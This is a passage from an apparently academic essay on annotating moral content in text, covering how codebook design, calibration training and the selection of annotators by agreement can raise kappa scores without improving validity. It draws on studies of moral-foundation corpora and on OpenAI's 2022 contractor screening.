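Some exclusions keep out obvious noise. Trager and colleagues tell annotators that a hashtag alone does not justify a moral label, and give the example "Having some fries with my drink #Equality".

Trager and colleagues also exclude the post that each Reddit comment replies to, mainly because the original posts are long, and this exclusion has a larger effect. A reply to the sister's post might read "And she's been there the longest," which adds to her complaint about fairness. Annotators who see only the reply will read it as a fact about somebody's job and correctly agree that its words express no moral concern. The corpus includes 1,339 comments from a forum called Am I the Asshole, where people pass judgment on stories that the annotators had not read. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and ask annotators to report lower confidence when they need more context.

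Exclusions can also define the concept itself. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five choices that a definition of hate speech should make: which groups count as targets, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text has to refer to the group, and what harm it might cause. Under its criteria, a threat such as "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech, even if the person threatened belongs to a targeted group, unless the writer adds a slur that connects the threat to that group. The paper lets a definition include dominant groups fully, exclude them, or apply a stricter test to them, such as counting only calls for violence.

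Khurana and colleagues argue that these choices should depend on the task, and that a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases. This is the best argument for exclusions. A team that studies political speech could exclude complaints about a single employer. Its annotators would then leave the sister's post unmarked. Readers of the codebook would know why, but someone who reused the labels without reading it could misinterpret them.

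### Merged categories

Suppose one annotator thinks the sister earns less because she is a woman and marks equality, while another thinks the company fails to reward her experience and marks proportionality. With a single fairness category, both would mark fairness, and the labels would not show their disagreement. If the first annotator marks 20 posts as equality and the second marks the same 20 as proportionality, they agree on none of them, but merging the two categories would make them agree on all 20.

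People who want equal outcomes and people who want rewards based on merit often disagree, for instance about whether all staff should get the same bonus. If a codebook uses the single label "fairness" for both views, a researcher comparing two political groups might conclude that they care about the same thing.

Trager and colleagues relabeled some of the older tweets under the split. A customer's tweet accusing the phone company O2 of fraud moved from cheating to disproportionality, as expected. But a retweeted news item about crowds chanting "No justice, no peace" moved from non-moral to proportionality. A pure split would only have divided the tweets that already counted as fairness, so in this case the revision also changed what counts as moral. Two versions of a codebook can use almost the same words for a concept and still apply it to different texts.

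Labels are easy to merge after the labeling is finished. To compare their corpus with the older one, Trager and colleagues counted a comment as fairness if it had either of the new labels. Splitting a merged label afterward means reading everything again, so it is usually better to collect the finer labels, even if their kappas look worse, and to report agreement on both the finer and the merged categories.

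### Larger units of text

The team that Harvey and colleagues interviewed expected agreement to rise when it moved from sentences to longer passages. The post about the sister shows why it might. "My sister trained all three new hires" expresses nothing moral by itself. If two annotators label the post sentence by sentence, one might find the unfairness in the gap in pay and the other in the sarcasm that follows, but both would say that the post as a whole expresses unfairness.

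Part of this gain is real, because a fragment can be ambiguous when its context is missing, and annotators who see more text can understand it better. Trager and colleagues note that Facebook posts are typically less ambiguous than tweets for this reason. Of all these devices, a larger unit is the most likely to improve how annotators understand the concept.

However, the label becomes less informative. Trager and colleagues expect the moral concern in a long Facebook post to appear in one or two sentences. A long account of a house move that calls the deposit "unfair" once would get the same label as a post entirely about unfair rents. Annotators would then be judging whether a post contains any concern about fairness, which is easier to agree on than whether the post is about fairness.

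### Worked examples

Most codebooks include labeled examples. These can convey things that are hard to define, and an annotator who finds the definition of proportionality too abstract can compare a new post with them. But annotators may match on the wrong feature. In Trager and colleagues' main set of examples, both tweets for proportionality contain the words "fair share". One is about wealth and power, and the other is about whether Bruce Springsteen pays his taxes. The sister's post neither contains the phrase nor mentions taxes. Annotators who learned from these two tweets and go by resemblance could all easily fail to label it as proportionality.

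There is good evidence that people pick up such patterns when they write items for a dataset. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test items, such as questions, after reading instructions with a few examples. For each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples, such as starting a question with "How long". On average, 72.7 percent of the examples and 60.5 percent of the items workers then wrote had this pattern.

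These figures could just mean that the pattern is natural for the task. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions.

| Pattern | Share of questions, with examples | Share of questions, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" (how long an event lasts) | 68% | 38% |
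| "What is the name" (whom or what a text refers to) | 32% | 8% |

When they had seen examples, the students also used fewer kinds of question, four instead of ten on the first task and five instead of nine on the second.

The test is small, and these people were writing text. Annotators who label posts cannot copy a phrase from an example, so the study does not show how strongly examples distort moral labels. But the same habit of following examples could well affect what annotators notice, and it would raise kappa because they would all look for the same surface feature. Parmar and colleagues recommend collecting a large and varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random sample, and a moral labeling project could do the same. If annotators who had learned from different examples still agreed, a shared phrase would be a less likely explanation.

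### Asking for features or asking for a verdict

A team can ask annotators whether certain features are present and then apply the rule to their answers, which seems more objective than asking them whether something breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two procedures give different results, even though logically they should give the same one.

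The researchers wrote four simple codes of conduct and collected 2,000 images or comments for each. Twenty people judged every object in each of two conditions. To collect factual-feature labels, the researchers showed participants no rule and asked whether each of three features was present. They counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of the three. To collect rule-violation labels, they showed participants the rule, asked whether the object broke it, and then had them select the features that justified their answer.

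Balagopalan and colleagues call the first kind "descriptive" and the second "normative". Their use of "descriptive" does not depend on whether annotators are asked for their own moral views, and it covers both of the approaches that Röttger and colleagues distinguished.

| Code | What breaks it | Extra violations with factual-feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 percentage points |
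| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about sensitive personal traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

On average, the gap always went in the same direction. For example, people were more likely to say that a dog was large than that it broke a rule against large dogs. When objects were compared individually, the two kinds of label differed significantly for 37.8 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments. Among meals whose features people had already disagreed about, the figure was 63 percent.

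The labels may have differed because people who read the rule knew more about the situation. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may show very little for a beach. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by adding a condition in which participants judged only the features but knew the purpose, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the rule-violation labels in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference. For comments, it increased the share of objects with significantly different labels from about 4 to 10 percent.

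Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small error, but finding a violation could mean someone loses their pet. This is still a hypothesis, though checks on part of the data found no evidence that question order or the word "violation" explained the difference.

The choice of question also affects models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested how well they predicted rule-violation judgments. Classifiers trained on factual-feature labels were less accurate and predicted violations too often. The drop in performance was comparable to adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels, or to discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

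It is less clear which labels are correct. Balagopalan and colleagues favor rule-violation labels because they think an automated judge should decide as people would. A platform could reply that its policy bans all obscene language, so annotators who let mild cases pass are misapplying it. But if the label is meant to record what people consider a violation, their leniency is part of the judgment, and a checklist of features removes it.

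For the sister's post, the feature question might be "Does the post describe someone who gets less than others for similar work?" The direct question would be "Does the writer complain of unfairness?" The feature question would probably get a yes for more posts, including neutral reports about salaries. It is hard to predict how many more, because the study dealt with verdicts on rule-breaking. Annotators who label what a text expresses aren't accusing anyone, so they have less reason to be lenient.

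### Recording which criterion decided the case

Whichever of these devices a codebook uses, the finished dataset records that two annotators marked fairness, but not whether they did so because of a cue word, a default or a resemblance to an example. Ruggeri and colleagues propose to record the reason by having annotators choose only criteria, without seeing the labels that the researchers later derive from the criteria.

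For fairness, the list might include "condemns unequal treatment of a group", "condemns a reward that does not match effort" and "appeals to loyalty within a group". For the sister's post, one annotator might choose only the item about unequal treatment, and another only the item about reward. Both choices convert to fairness, but researchers can see from the record that the annotators had different reasons.

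Ruggeri and colleagues' trial on subjective and objective sentences suggests that annotators often differ in their reasons for a label. One pair chose criteria, from which the researchers derived the labels. Their alpha on those labels was 0.46 for the first 100 sentences and 0.58 for the second, but on the criteria themselves it was only 0.29 and 0.39. The pair that labeled directly reached 0.54 and 0.62. When the annotators discussed their disagreements, they settled 72 by adopting one person's choice of criteria and 15 by combining both choices. In 25 cases they chose new criteria, which suggests that neither person's first reason had been quite right.

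The record is also useful when the codebook changes. If the annotators of the older tweets had noted whether each fairness complaint concerned equal treatment or merit, researchers could have split the category without reading those tweets again. With such a record, a team that rewrites one criterion can relabel only the items that depended on it.

The method took two and a half times as long in the trial, and it only works if the team can break its concept into separate criteria. If fairness includes something that no criterion mentions, annotators have no way to record it. Ruggeri and colleagues hide the labels because annotators might otherwise choose a label first and look for a justification afterward. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that deriving verdicts from features produced the extra violations for dogs and school meals, so labels derived from criteria may not match the ones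 annotators would have given directly.

A team that cannot use the method on a whole dataset could use it on a few hundred posts and have other annotators label the same posts in the ordinary way. The team would learn how often its annotators agree for different reasons, and whether annotators find more complaints of unfairness when they work from criteria than when they are simply asked.

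## Training annotators and running calibration rounds

Annotators seldom apply a codebook the way its writers intended after one reading, so teams that label moral content usually train them, often with calibration rounds. If kappa climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 over several rounds, the annotators may have learned what purity means, or only how their team has decided to use the word.

### How a calibration round works

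In a typical round, each annotator independently labels the same batch of perhaps 50 posts. Someone then computes agreement and lists the posts with conflicting labels. The annotators meet to explain their choices, and for each conflict they may change a label, add a rule or an example to the codebook, or let the disagreement stand. The team repeats the process with a new batch until agreement reaches its target.

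Hoover and colleagues asked their annotators to keep a log of difficult tweets to discuss at meetings. Their example is prayer, which may express purity, but may also express care when it is for someone else's well-being. They accept both labels but ask annotators to apply them with some restraint, so that the corpus does not exaggerate how often people express either value.

Suppose three annotators read the invented tweet "Praying for everyone on the coast tonight." One labels it care, another labels it care and purity, and the third gives it no moral label because people say this without meaning much. After ten minutes of discussion they settle on care alone, and they give the next hundred tweets about praying the same label.

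According to *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, annotators in one line of research on moral content in the media typically train for two to three months, labeling examples together, discussing the instructions aloud and completing weekly assignments. The paper also quotes Krippendorff's description of analysts who spent months changing categories and instructions "until the coders felt comfortable with what was expected of them". He adds that analysts typically keep testing reliability during this period until it is high enough.

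### Misreadings, concepts and conventions

Agreement can rise simply because annotators stop making slips. Hoover and colleagues code care as HP and harm as HN, where H stands for the harm foundation and P and N for its positive and negative sides, so a new annotator could easily type HP for a tweet about harm. Another might read the coding guide's example "OMG I am going to MURDER THAT DOG, it is just TOO CUTE" as a threat. Such slips occur in all sorts of posts, including easy ones. Annotators tend to correct them as soon as they see the post again, before anyone has argued with them, and nothing is lost when a calibration round removes them.

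A calibration round can also teach annotators the concept behind a label. An annotator who thinks purity is about sex and hygiene might learn, from a tweet about a vandalized grave, that it covers anything people hold sacred. If she understands this, she will recognize purity in posts unlike any the team discussed, such as a complaint about a hotel on a holy mountain. She should then agree more with her team on new topics as well as familiar ones, and with annotators whom another team trained on different examples.

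The decision about prayers is different, because the team adopted a convention. The idea of purity doesn't require annotators to leave out the purity label when someone prays for other people's safety. After the meeting, agreement would jump on prayers and stay the same elsewhere, and the share of tweets labeled as purity would drop abruptly. Agreement with another team's annotators might not improve, since that team may have made the opposite decision about prayers.

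The example of 200 posts from earlier shows how large this effect can be. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.57, and a default answer for the 30 doubtful posts raised it to 1. Now imagine two teams that label the same posts. One agrees in its meetings to mark the doubtful posts as fairness, and the other agrees to leave them unmarked. Kappa within each team is 1. But annotators on the first team mark 60 posts and those on the second mark 30, so two people from different teams agree on only 170. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.64, and kappa between the teams is

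(0.85 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.58

That is about what the two annotators achieved before training. A project with only one team cannot calculate this figure, so it cannot detect the problem.

Training is a good way to spread such a convention when a platform only needs its moderators to treat all prayers alike. But when a researcher wants to measure purity, each such convention changes what the label measures.

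Training is also well justified when the goal is to measure a moral concept, because the names of the moral foundations are technical terms. Few people would guess that "authority" includes respect for tradition, or that "purity" covers a complaint about a hotel. Hoover and colleagues say that moral labels take considerably more expertise and training than labels for positive or negative tone. If annotators disagree because half of them don't understand the categories, their disagreement is not evidence of moral diversity.

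### What annotators learn outside the codebook

Readers can find the conventions a team writes into its codebook, but annotators can also pick up unwritten habits in meetings, such as how readily to assume sarcasm or which topics the project leader tends to see as moral. If those habits account for part of the agreement, other people who follow the published codebook will not be able to reproduce that agreement.

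In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions. They were looking for moralizations, which are passages that invoke a moral value to support a demand. A call to stop eating meat because animals suffer is a moralization, but a neutral description of research on child poverty is not, even though it mentions a moral problem.

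Two annotators first decided independently whether each passage was a moralization. They reached a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Six annotators then practiced on 200 of the moralizations, marking the values, the demands and the people involved. The team used this pilot to find unclear categories and ambiguous examples. Before the full labeling began, it added examples and rules for special cases to its manual.

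Revising the manual before the full labeling was the right order, because all the later labels follow the revised version. But the agreement score of 0.71 comes from the earlier yes-or-no step, so it doesn't show whether the revision helped. In the full labeling, one annotator marked up each passage and another reviewed the result, because having two people label everything separately would have taken too long. The reviewer may well catch mistakes, but because they can see the first person's labels, agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

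Becker and colleagues later gave 150 passages and the same detailed instructions to five people who had worked on the project for different lengths of time. The two students, with a few months' experience, labeled 23 to 24 percent of the passages as moralizations. The three experts, with more than a year's experience, averaged 38 percent and agreed with one another more than the students did. Becker and colleagues suggest that people's everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than the project's definition, and that annotators see more cases as they get used to it.

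Since everyone had the same instructions, the experts were probably relying on something they had learned elsewhere. They may have become better at noticing unstated demands, or they may have become used to reading demands into passages where most people would see none. Either would make the experts agree with one another, and five annotators are too few to tell which happened.

The project also found that two annotators can agree well and still miss much of what their team is looking for. Its procedure produced a kappa of 0.71, but when three experts rechecked the passages labeled non-moralizing in the 1,584-passage test set, they added 278 moralizations. Moralizations now make up 45 percent of that set, compared with about 18 percent of the rest of the corpus, and Becker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the extra checking.

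### Agreement on moral foundations in the news

In the first four studies in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, more training increased agreement very little. One would expect training to increase agreement whether it teaches a concept or only a set of conventions.

The paper begins with the agreement that earlier studies of moral foundations had reported. Most of the coefficients are above 0.7.

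| What annotators labeled | Number of annotators | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The context of moral words in sermons | 4 | Alpha 0.79, foundations pooled |
| Newspaper articles, rated from 0 to 6 | 7 | Alpha 0.73, foundations pooled |
| Scenes of moral conflict in children's television | 3 | Alpha 0.73 to 1.00 |
| Summaries of film plots | 2, both researchers on the study | Alpha 0.68, all categories pooled |

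Two other alphas were zero because at least one annotator had marked the category absent from every program. Excluding those, the lowest coefficient was 0.67.

For their own studies, the researchers collected political articles from four American and international news outlets and selected those containing words associated with the moral foundations. Annotators named the most salient foundation in each article, or said that it had none, and then named the second most salient. The researchers added liberty to the usual five foundations, giving annotators six to choose from.

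Everyone began with about an hour of training on an online platform. They read definitions and instructions, studied practice articles with the answers supplied, and had to pass comprehension checks before they could start. After that, the amount of training varied widely:

- Nineteen students took year-long honors seminars on the theory. They had weekly training meetings and homework, and they later presented their results at a university conference.
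- Three research assistants attended a one-hour meeting every week for two academic quarters.
- More than 220 students labeled articles for course credit and got no further training.

The researchers calculated agreement for every pair of annotators in a group and averaged the results.

| Group | Alpha, main foundation | Alpha, main or second foundation | Kappa, main foundation | Kappa, people and organizations in the article |
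|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors students | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Research assistants | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Course-credit students | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The honors students did best on every measure, so their training may have helped a little. When annotators labeled the people and organizations in an article instead of the whole article, the honors students' kappa was more than twice that of the course-credit students. But 0.21 is very poor agreement for people who had spent months studying the categories.

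Two honors students, whom the researchers present as a representative pair, both identified a main moral foundation in the same 126 articles, and they chose the same one for 53. One student labeled 25 articles as authority. The other labeled four of those as authority, nine as fairness and seven as care. One student chose purity six times and the other once, but never for the same article.

The researchers also looked at what predicted agreement between pairs of annotators. Pairs agreed less on articles with a more varied vocabulary, and more when they felt confident and when they had similar political attitudes. The researchers conclude that disagreement is not just noise. The link with political attitudes supports this, but all the predictors together explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in agreement.

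The researchers argue that months of training achieved so little because moral intuitions are fast and mostly unconscious, so training, which relies on deliberation, cannot do much to override them. That may be true of their instructions, which followed a tradition of having annotators consider how a story engages their own moral intuitions, but it is unlikely to be true of every codebook. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines produced a kappa of 0.78 without months of meetings, among people who presumably had different intuitions about hate speech.

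The most likely reason for the contrast is that the hate speech guidelines specified how to label particular kinds of posts, while the honors students had learned a theory of broad moral values and then had to judge which one dominated a long article. Even after another month of studying the definitions, they would not know whether a story about police budgets is mainly about authority or fairness. A rule for such stories would let them decide, though it might be arbitrary.

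### The highlighting task

In their last two studies, the researchers assigned each annotator a foundation and asked them to highlight passages related to it, instead of asking which foundation dominates an article. In the fifth study, 227 students did this after brief training that included a seven-minute video. In the sixth, 557 members of the American public did it after similar training. One of the five rules on their instruction sheet was "when in doubt, don't highlight".

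Alpha was a poor fit for this task because annotators chose their own passages. The researchers instead compared the words in each highlight with the words in other annotators' highlights of the same article. A passage highlighted for care counted as a match if it was, on average, more similar to other care highlights than to highlights for any other foundation. With five foundations, random highlighting should produce a match about 20 percent of the time.

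The students' highlights matched 23 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the foundation and on whether the students had trained on one foundation or all five. The public's highlights matched 22 to 31 percent of the time. For every foundation, the real annotators did significantly better than simulated annotators who highlighted passages at random.

The researchers call this agreement acceptable and recommend a large crowd with simple training over a small group of experts. The results show that people with little training highlight different words for different foundations, but not that they agree better than the honors students, because a match rate of 30 percent cannot be compared with an alpha of 0.14. The task was also easier. Annotators already knew which foundation to look for, and the students in the fifth study worked on 20 articles chosen because earlier annotators had agreed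 on them relatively well.

A crowd's average labels may still be quite stable, as they were for the German tweets that Ross and colleagues studied. That is a good reason to collect many labels for each article, but it doesn't make a single annotator's label more reliable.

### Whether earlier teams inflated their agreement

The researchers suspect that earlier teams reported higher agreement because their annotators had influenced one another. In many of those studies, the annotators belonged to the research team or could talk to each other during training and sometimes during labeling. They may have adapted to each other's labels, and perhaps to the results the team hoped for. The online platform let people train and label separately, which the researchers consider a major reason for the low agreement in their own study.

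The study's own results fit this explanation poorly, although it is plausible. The honors students and the research assistants met every week but still had average alphas of 0.14 and 0.10. If contact between annotators were enough to raise alpha above 0.7, these groups should have agreed far more than the course-credit students, who had no such meetings. Perhaps the weekly meetings dealt with general questions, while earlier teams spent months going through examples together. If so, the kind of contact matters, and the study did not vary it in a controlled way.

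There are several other possible reasons for the gap:

- News is difficult material. The researchers themselves call it a worst case, because reporters try to deliver unbiased information, whereas a drama puts its moral conflicts on display.
- Choosing the most salient foundation is harder than saying whether a foundation is present, as Hoover and colleagues also found. This can't be the whole explanation, because counting a match on either the main or the second foundation raised the honors students' alpha only to 0.18.
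- Some earlier teams had easier tasks, such as judging newspaper headlines, or reported one coefficient for all foundations together. As Artstein's example of questions and statements showed, pooling can hide poor agreement on individual categories.
- Teams whose annotators agreed poorly may never have published their results.

The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned articles, but not people, to the groups. Students who sign up for a year-long honors seminar probably differ from those who need an hour of course credit, most obviously in motivation. Greater motivation should have helped the honors students, which makes their low alpha more surprising. Every group also completed the online training, so the studies compare a lot of training with a little and have no untrained group.

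The six studies count against any claim that training always raises agreement, but for these reasons they do not establish that earlier figures were inflated. Three months of annotator training is not in itself evidence about the labels, so a team that cites it to defend them should at least show how much agreement changed during that time.

The idea about mutual influence would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to work alone or in small teams that meet, and give everyone the same articles. If meetings mainly make colleagues copy one another, annotators should agree with their own team much more than with other teams. If meetings teach the concept, agreement between teams should rise as well.

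### Two corpora that warn against too much agreement

Some researchers limit training on purpose. Hoover and colleagues argue that training should give annotators a shared set of concepts and a few rules of thumb without "fabricating agreement". They reason that no objective standard exists for checking a moral label, so consensus is the nearest substitute. If trained annotators still disagree about whether a tweet expresses loyalty, its connection to loyalty may be weak or even illusory, and training them until they agree would hide that. They therefore told annotators to aim for consistency but avoid shortcuts that would raise agreement by compromising their own judgment.

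Their agreement figures seem to result from such a policy. Two of their seven topics were the Black Lives Matter movement and the Baltimore protests after Freddie Gray's death.

| Label | Black Lives Matter: kappa | Black Lives Matter: PABAK | Baltimore: kappa | Baltimore: PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Harm | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
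| Cheating | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Loyalty | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Betrayal | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Authority | 0.54 | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| Subversion | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Purity | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Degradation | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Measured by kappa, annotators agreed about authority no better than chance on the Baltimore tweets, although the PABAK figures for authority, 0.90 and 0.85, suggest that the training worked about equally well for both topics. Only 17 of the 5,593 Baltimore tweets ended up with the label. Annotators easily agreed that nearly all tweets have nothing to do with authority, but not on which ones do.

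The same project and coding guide produced kappas for authority of 0.54 and −0.01. Agreement depends heavily on the material, so a team cannot assume that annotators who agreed in a calibration round on one topic will agree on the next.

The warning against fabricated agreement is sensible when a tweet allows several readings. But Hoover and colleagues' approach produces the mixture of written rule and personal judgment that Röttger and colleagues object to. Kappa alone doesn't prove that a team has preserved real moral disagreement or taught the concept.

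Later work on the corpus suggests that annotators still differed after training. When Ren and colleagues' model took account of who had labeled each tweet, its F1 score rose by about 20 points for authority and 19 for purity, but only 10 for care and 7 for fairness. Annotators differed in which labels they favored, not just in how many they used. Two annotators who had seen similar tweets both leaned toward harm and away from care, but one was reluctant to mark fairness and the other marked it readily.

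Ren and colleagues count 23 annotators in the data, not the 13 that Hoover and colleagues report, and also found that some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. This is a problem for any claim about the training as a whole, because agreement coefficients such as kappa only compare people who labeled the same tweets. If two such groups had adopted opposite rules for labeling prayers, no coefficient would reveal it. The model may also have learned about the topics a person worked on as well as about the person.

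Cao and colleagues give almost the same warning in the guide for their Weibo corpus. They write that resolving too many disagreements can artificially inflate reliability, and that training should not fabricate agreement. Yet when their three annotators disagreed on a post, they discussed it until they reached a consensus.

Cao and colleagues report kappas from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals, but they do not state whether they calculated these before or after the discussions. If the annotators had already resolved every disagreement, kappa would have been 1 for every topic, so at least the lower figures probably come from the original labels. They suggest that some topics are more explicitly moral, and posts about animal protection may well be easy to label. Without the original labels, however, readers cannot rule out that discussion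 contributed to the 0.92.

### Keeping the evidence usable

Discussion is often the quickest way to discover that a codebook is unclear. It doesn't weaken the evidence of reliability as long as the team excludes labels produced through discussion from the published kappa.

When the calibration rounds end, the team should freeze the codebook and publish that version. If a later problem requires a new rule, the team should relabel the posts it affects. Otherwise, posts labeled before and after the change will follow different rules. Suppose a project labels tweets in the order people wrote them, and its annotators stop counting prayers as purity halfway through. Anyone who used the data would see an apparent sudden decline in concern for purity, caused only by the rule change.

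The team should also keep every label from before discussion along with its revision, so that other researchers can calculate agreement on both and see how the labels changed. The changes will go in all directions if annotators mostly corrected their own slips. If most changes were toward the label the project leader preferred, the meeting may have taught annotators the leader's opinion.

Finally, the published kappa should come from fresh posts that annotators label independently after the codebook is frozen. Posts from the calibration rounds are unsuitable because annotators remember their decisions about them. Even if each round uses new posts, the last round's kappa is likely to be too high if the team stops as soon as it gets a good result. For example, if two annotators' true kappa is 0.7 and training never improves it, about one round in five will produce a kappa of at least 0.8 by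 chance, assuming 50 posts per round and fairness as common as in the earlier example. A team that stops at the first such round has roughly a 70 percent chance of reaching its 0.8 target within five rounds. A final test avoids this problem if the team reports the result whatever it is.

The team should include in that test some posts on a topic that never came up in training. If all the posts resemble the ones discussed in training, high agreement may only mean that annotators remember the conventions from those discussions. High agreement on the new topic is better evidence that they have learned something general, but showing that they have learned the moral concept takes separate tests of validity.

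It would also help to have a few people label the same posts after reading the codebook but without attending any meetings. If the trained annotators have a kappa of 0.8 with one another but only 0.5 with these readers, they probably learned something in the meetings that the codebook leaves out. The team should try to write it into the codebook, then repeat the test with new posts and new readers.

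## Selecting annotators and items by their agreement

Training changes how people label, but a team can also raise kappa without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whose labels to use or which posts to keep. Kappa rises both when the team removes people who click at random, which is ordinary quality control, and when it removes careful people who disagree with the researchers.

### What a qualification test measures

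Depending on its questions, a qualification test can check for quite different things:

- **Attention and language.** An item such as "Whatever this post is about, choose 'purity'" catches people who don't read the instructions or can't understand them.
- **Understanding of the codebook.** Anyone who has understood that the betrayal label records the writer's view will mark the post about Dana, who called the police on her brother, even if they think Dana was right.
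- **Agreement with the researchers' moral views.** If the test asks whether it is wrong to read your partner's messages while they sleep, and the answer key has "wrong", a careful annotator who finds it acceptable will fail.

Attention checks suit any project, and codebook tests suit prescriptive ones. A moral answer key would defeat the purpose of a descriptive project.

It is often unclear whether a gold item tests understanding of the codebook or agreement with the researchers. An item that asks whether the post about the underpaid sister expresses loyalty tests understanding only if the codebook settles the question. If it doesn't, the gold answer is the researchers' own reading, and an annotator who fails may have understood the codebook perfectly. Gold items hidden in the ordinary work have the same weakness, and if a team dismisses annotators who miss them, the range of views may narrow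 as the project goes on.

### Two views in one pool

Suppose a project asks a large pool of annotators whether each of 100 acts is wrong. Sixty percent of the annotators hold view A, 40 percent hold view B, and everyone applies their view without mistakes.

| Number of acts | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 35 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 30 | Wrong | Acceptable |

Two randomly chosen annotators share a view with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and then they agree on every act. Otherwise they agree on 70 of the 100. Average agreement is therefore 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.70 = 0.856. The pool as a whole answers "wrong" 53 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.53² + 0.47² = 0.502, and Fleiss' kappa is

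(0.856 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.71

Now the team adds a test that only holders of view A pass. Agreement and kappa both rise to 1.00. A test that only holders of view B pass would also have raised both to 1.00, but the dataset would then have 35 acts labeled "wrong" instead of 65.

A test can exclude holders of view B even if the team doesn't aim it at the disputed acts. Suppose the researchers hold view A, pick ten of the 100 acts at random for the test and require eight correct answers. Every holder of view B fails if the ten include at least three disputed acts, which happens in about 63 percent of draws. Removing only some holders of view B also has a large effect. If 90 percent of the remaining annotators hold view A, kappa is already 0.89.

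Selection can favor the majority even without an answer key. On average, a holder of view A agrees with the rest of the pool on 88 percent of acts, and a holder of view B on 82 percent. If the team ranks annotators by how often they agree with everyone else and keeps those at the top, it keeps only holders of view A. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, includes a similar simulation. When one group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group's labels rarely passed the test. The paper treats this result as correct if the goal is to preserve what annotators share, and recommends variants of the test for researchers who want to represent each perspective.

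Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines can produce high agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, therefore goes too far when it argues that high agreement scores require teams to eliminate divergent annotators or labels. But the final kappa alone doesn't show whether a team wrote better guidelines or removed annotators who disagreed.

### Five annotators out of 27

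The Reddit corpus is an example of selection by agreement. Trager and colleagues began with 27 undergraduate research assistants, who spent two months on lectures, readings, discussions and practice labeling. The researchers then chose the five best performers to do the rest of the work, based on their reliability with other annotators and their commitment to the project. At least three of these five labeled each comment.

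This is a sensible way to staff a long project, since annotators who label erratically or stop turning up are of little use. But if the 27 had been divided like the pool in the example, the five with the highest agreement would all have held the majority view. Trager and colleagues report that their annotators were more liberal than the average American and came from wealthier families. These differences may only reflect who studies at a private university. Comparing the five with the other 22 would show whether selecting by agreement increased them.

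Even annotators whom the researchers had chosen partly for their agreement often disagreed about which comments expressed a given value. Most of the kappas are low, which Trager and colleagues attribute to the rarity of moral language. The prevalence-adjusted figures are medium to high, though *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which reuses the data, calls them "relatively medium" for both this corpus and the older Twitter one.

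Trager and colleagues repeat the warning of Hoover and colleagues that training for agreement can suppress real variation in people's judgments, but choosing annotators by their agreement can remove the same variation later. The published coefficients also cover only the five people who remained, so another team that trained 27 students in the same way and kept them all should probably expect lower ones.

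### How OpenAI screened annotators in 2022

In 2022 OpenAI used a similar screen to choose the people whose preferences would shape a language model. InstructGPT was a version of its model GPT-3 that learned to follow instructions from answers people had written and from their rankings of the model's answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and judged candidates in four ways:

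- They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text. The researchers had labeled the same text and measured how often candidates agreed with them.
- They ranked answers from the model by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7.
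- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire by demographic group and wanted a team that covered many areas.

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. In the two-view example, holders of view B agree with researchers who hold view A on 70 percent of acts, so they would fall just short of the 75 percent cutoff. People's politics probably affect which political or judgmental texts they flag, so OpenAI's cutoff could have excluded some careful candidates for their opinions.

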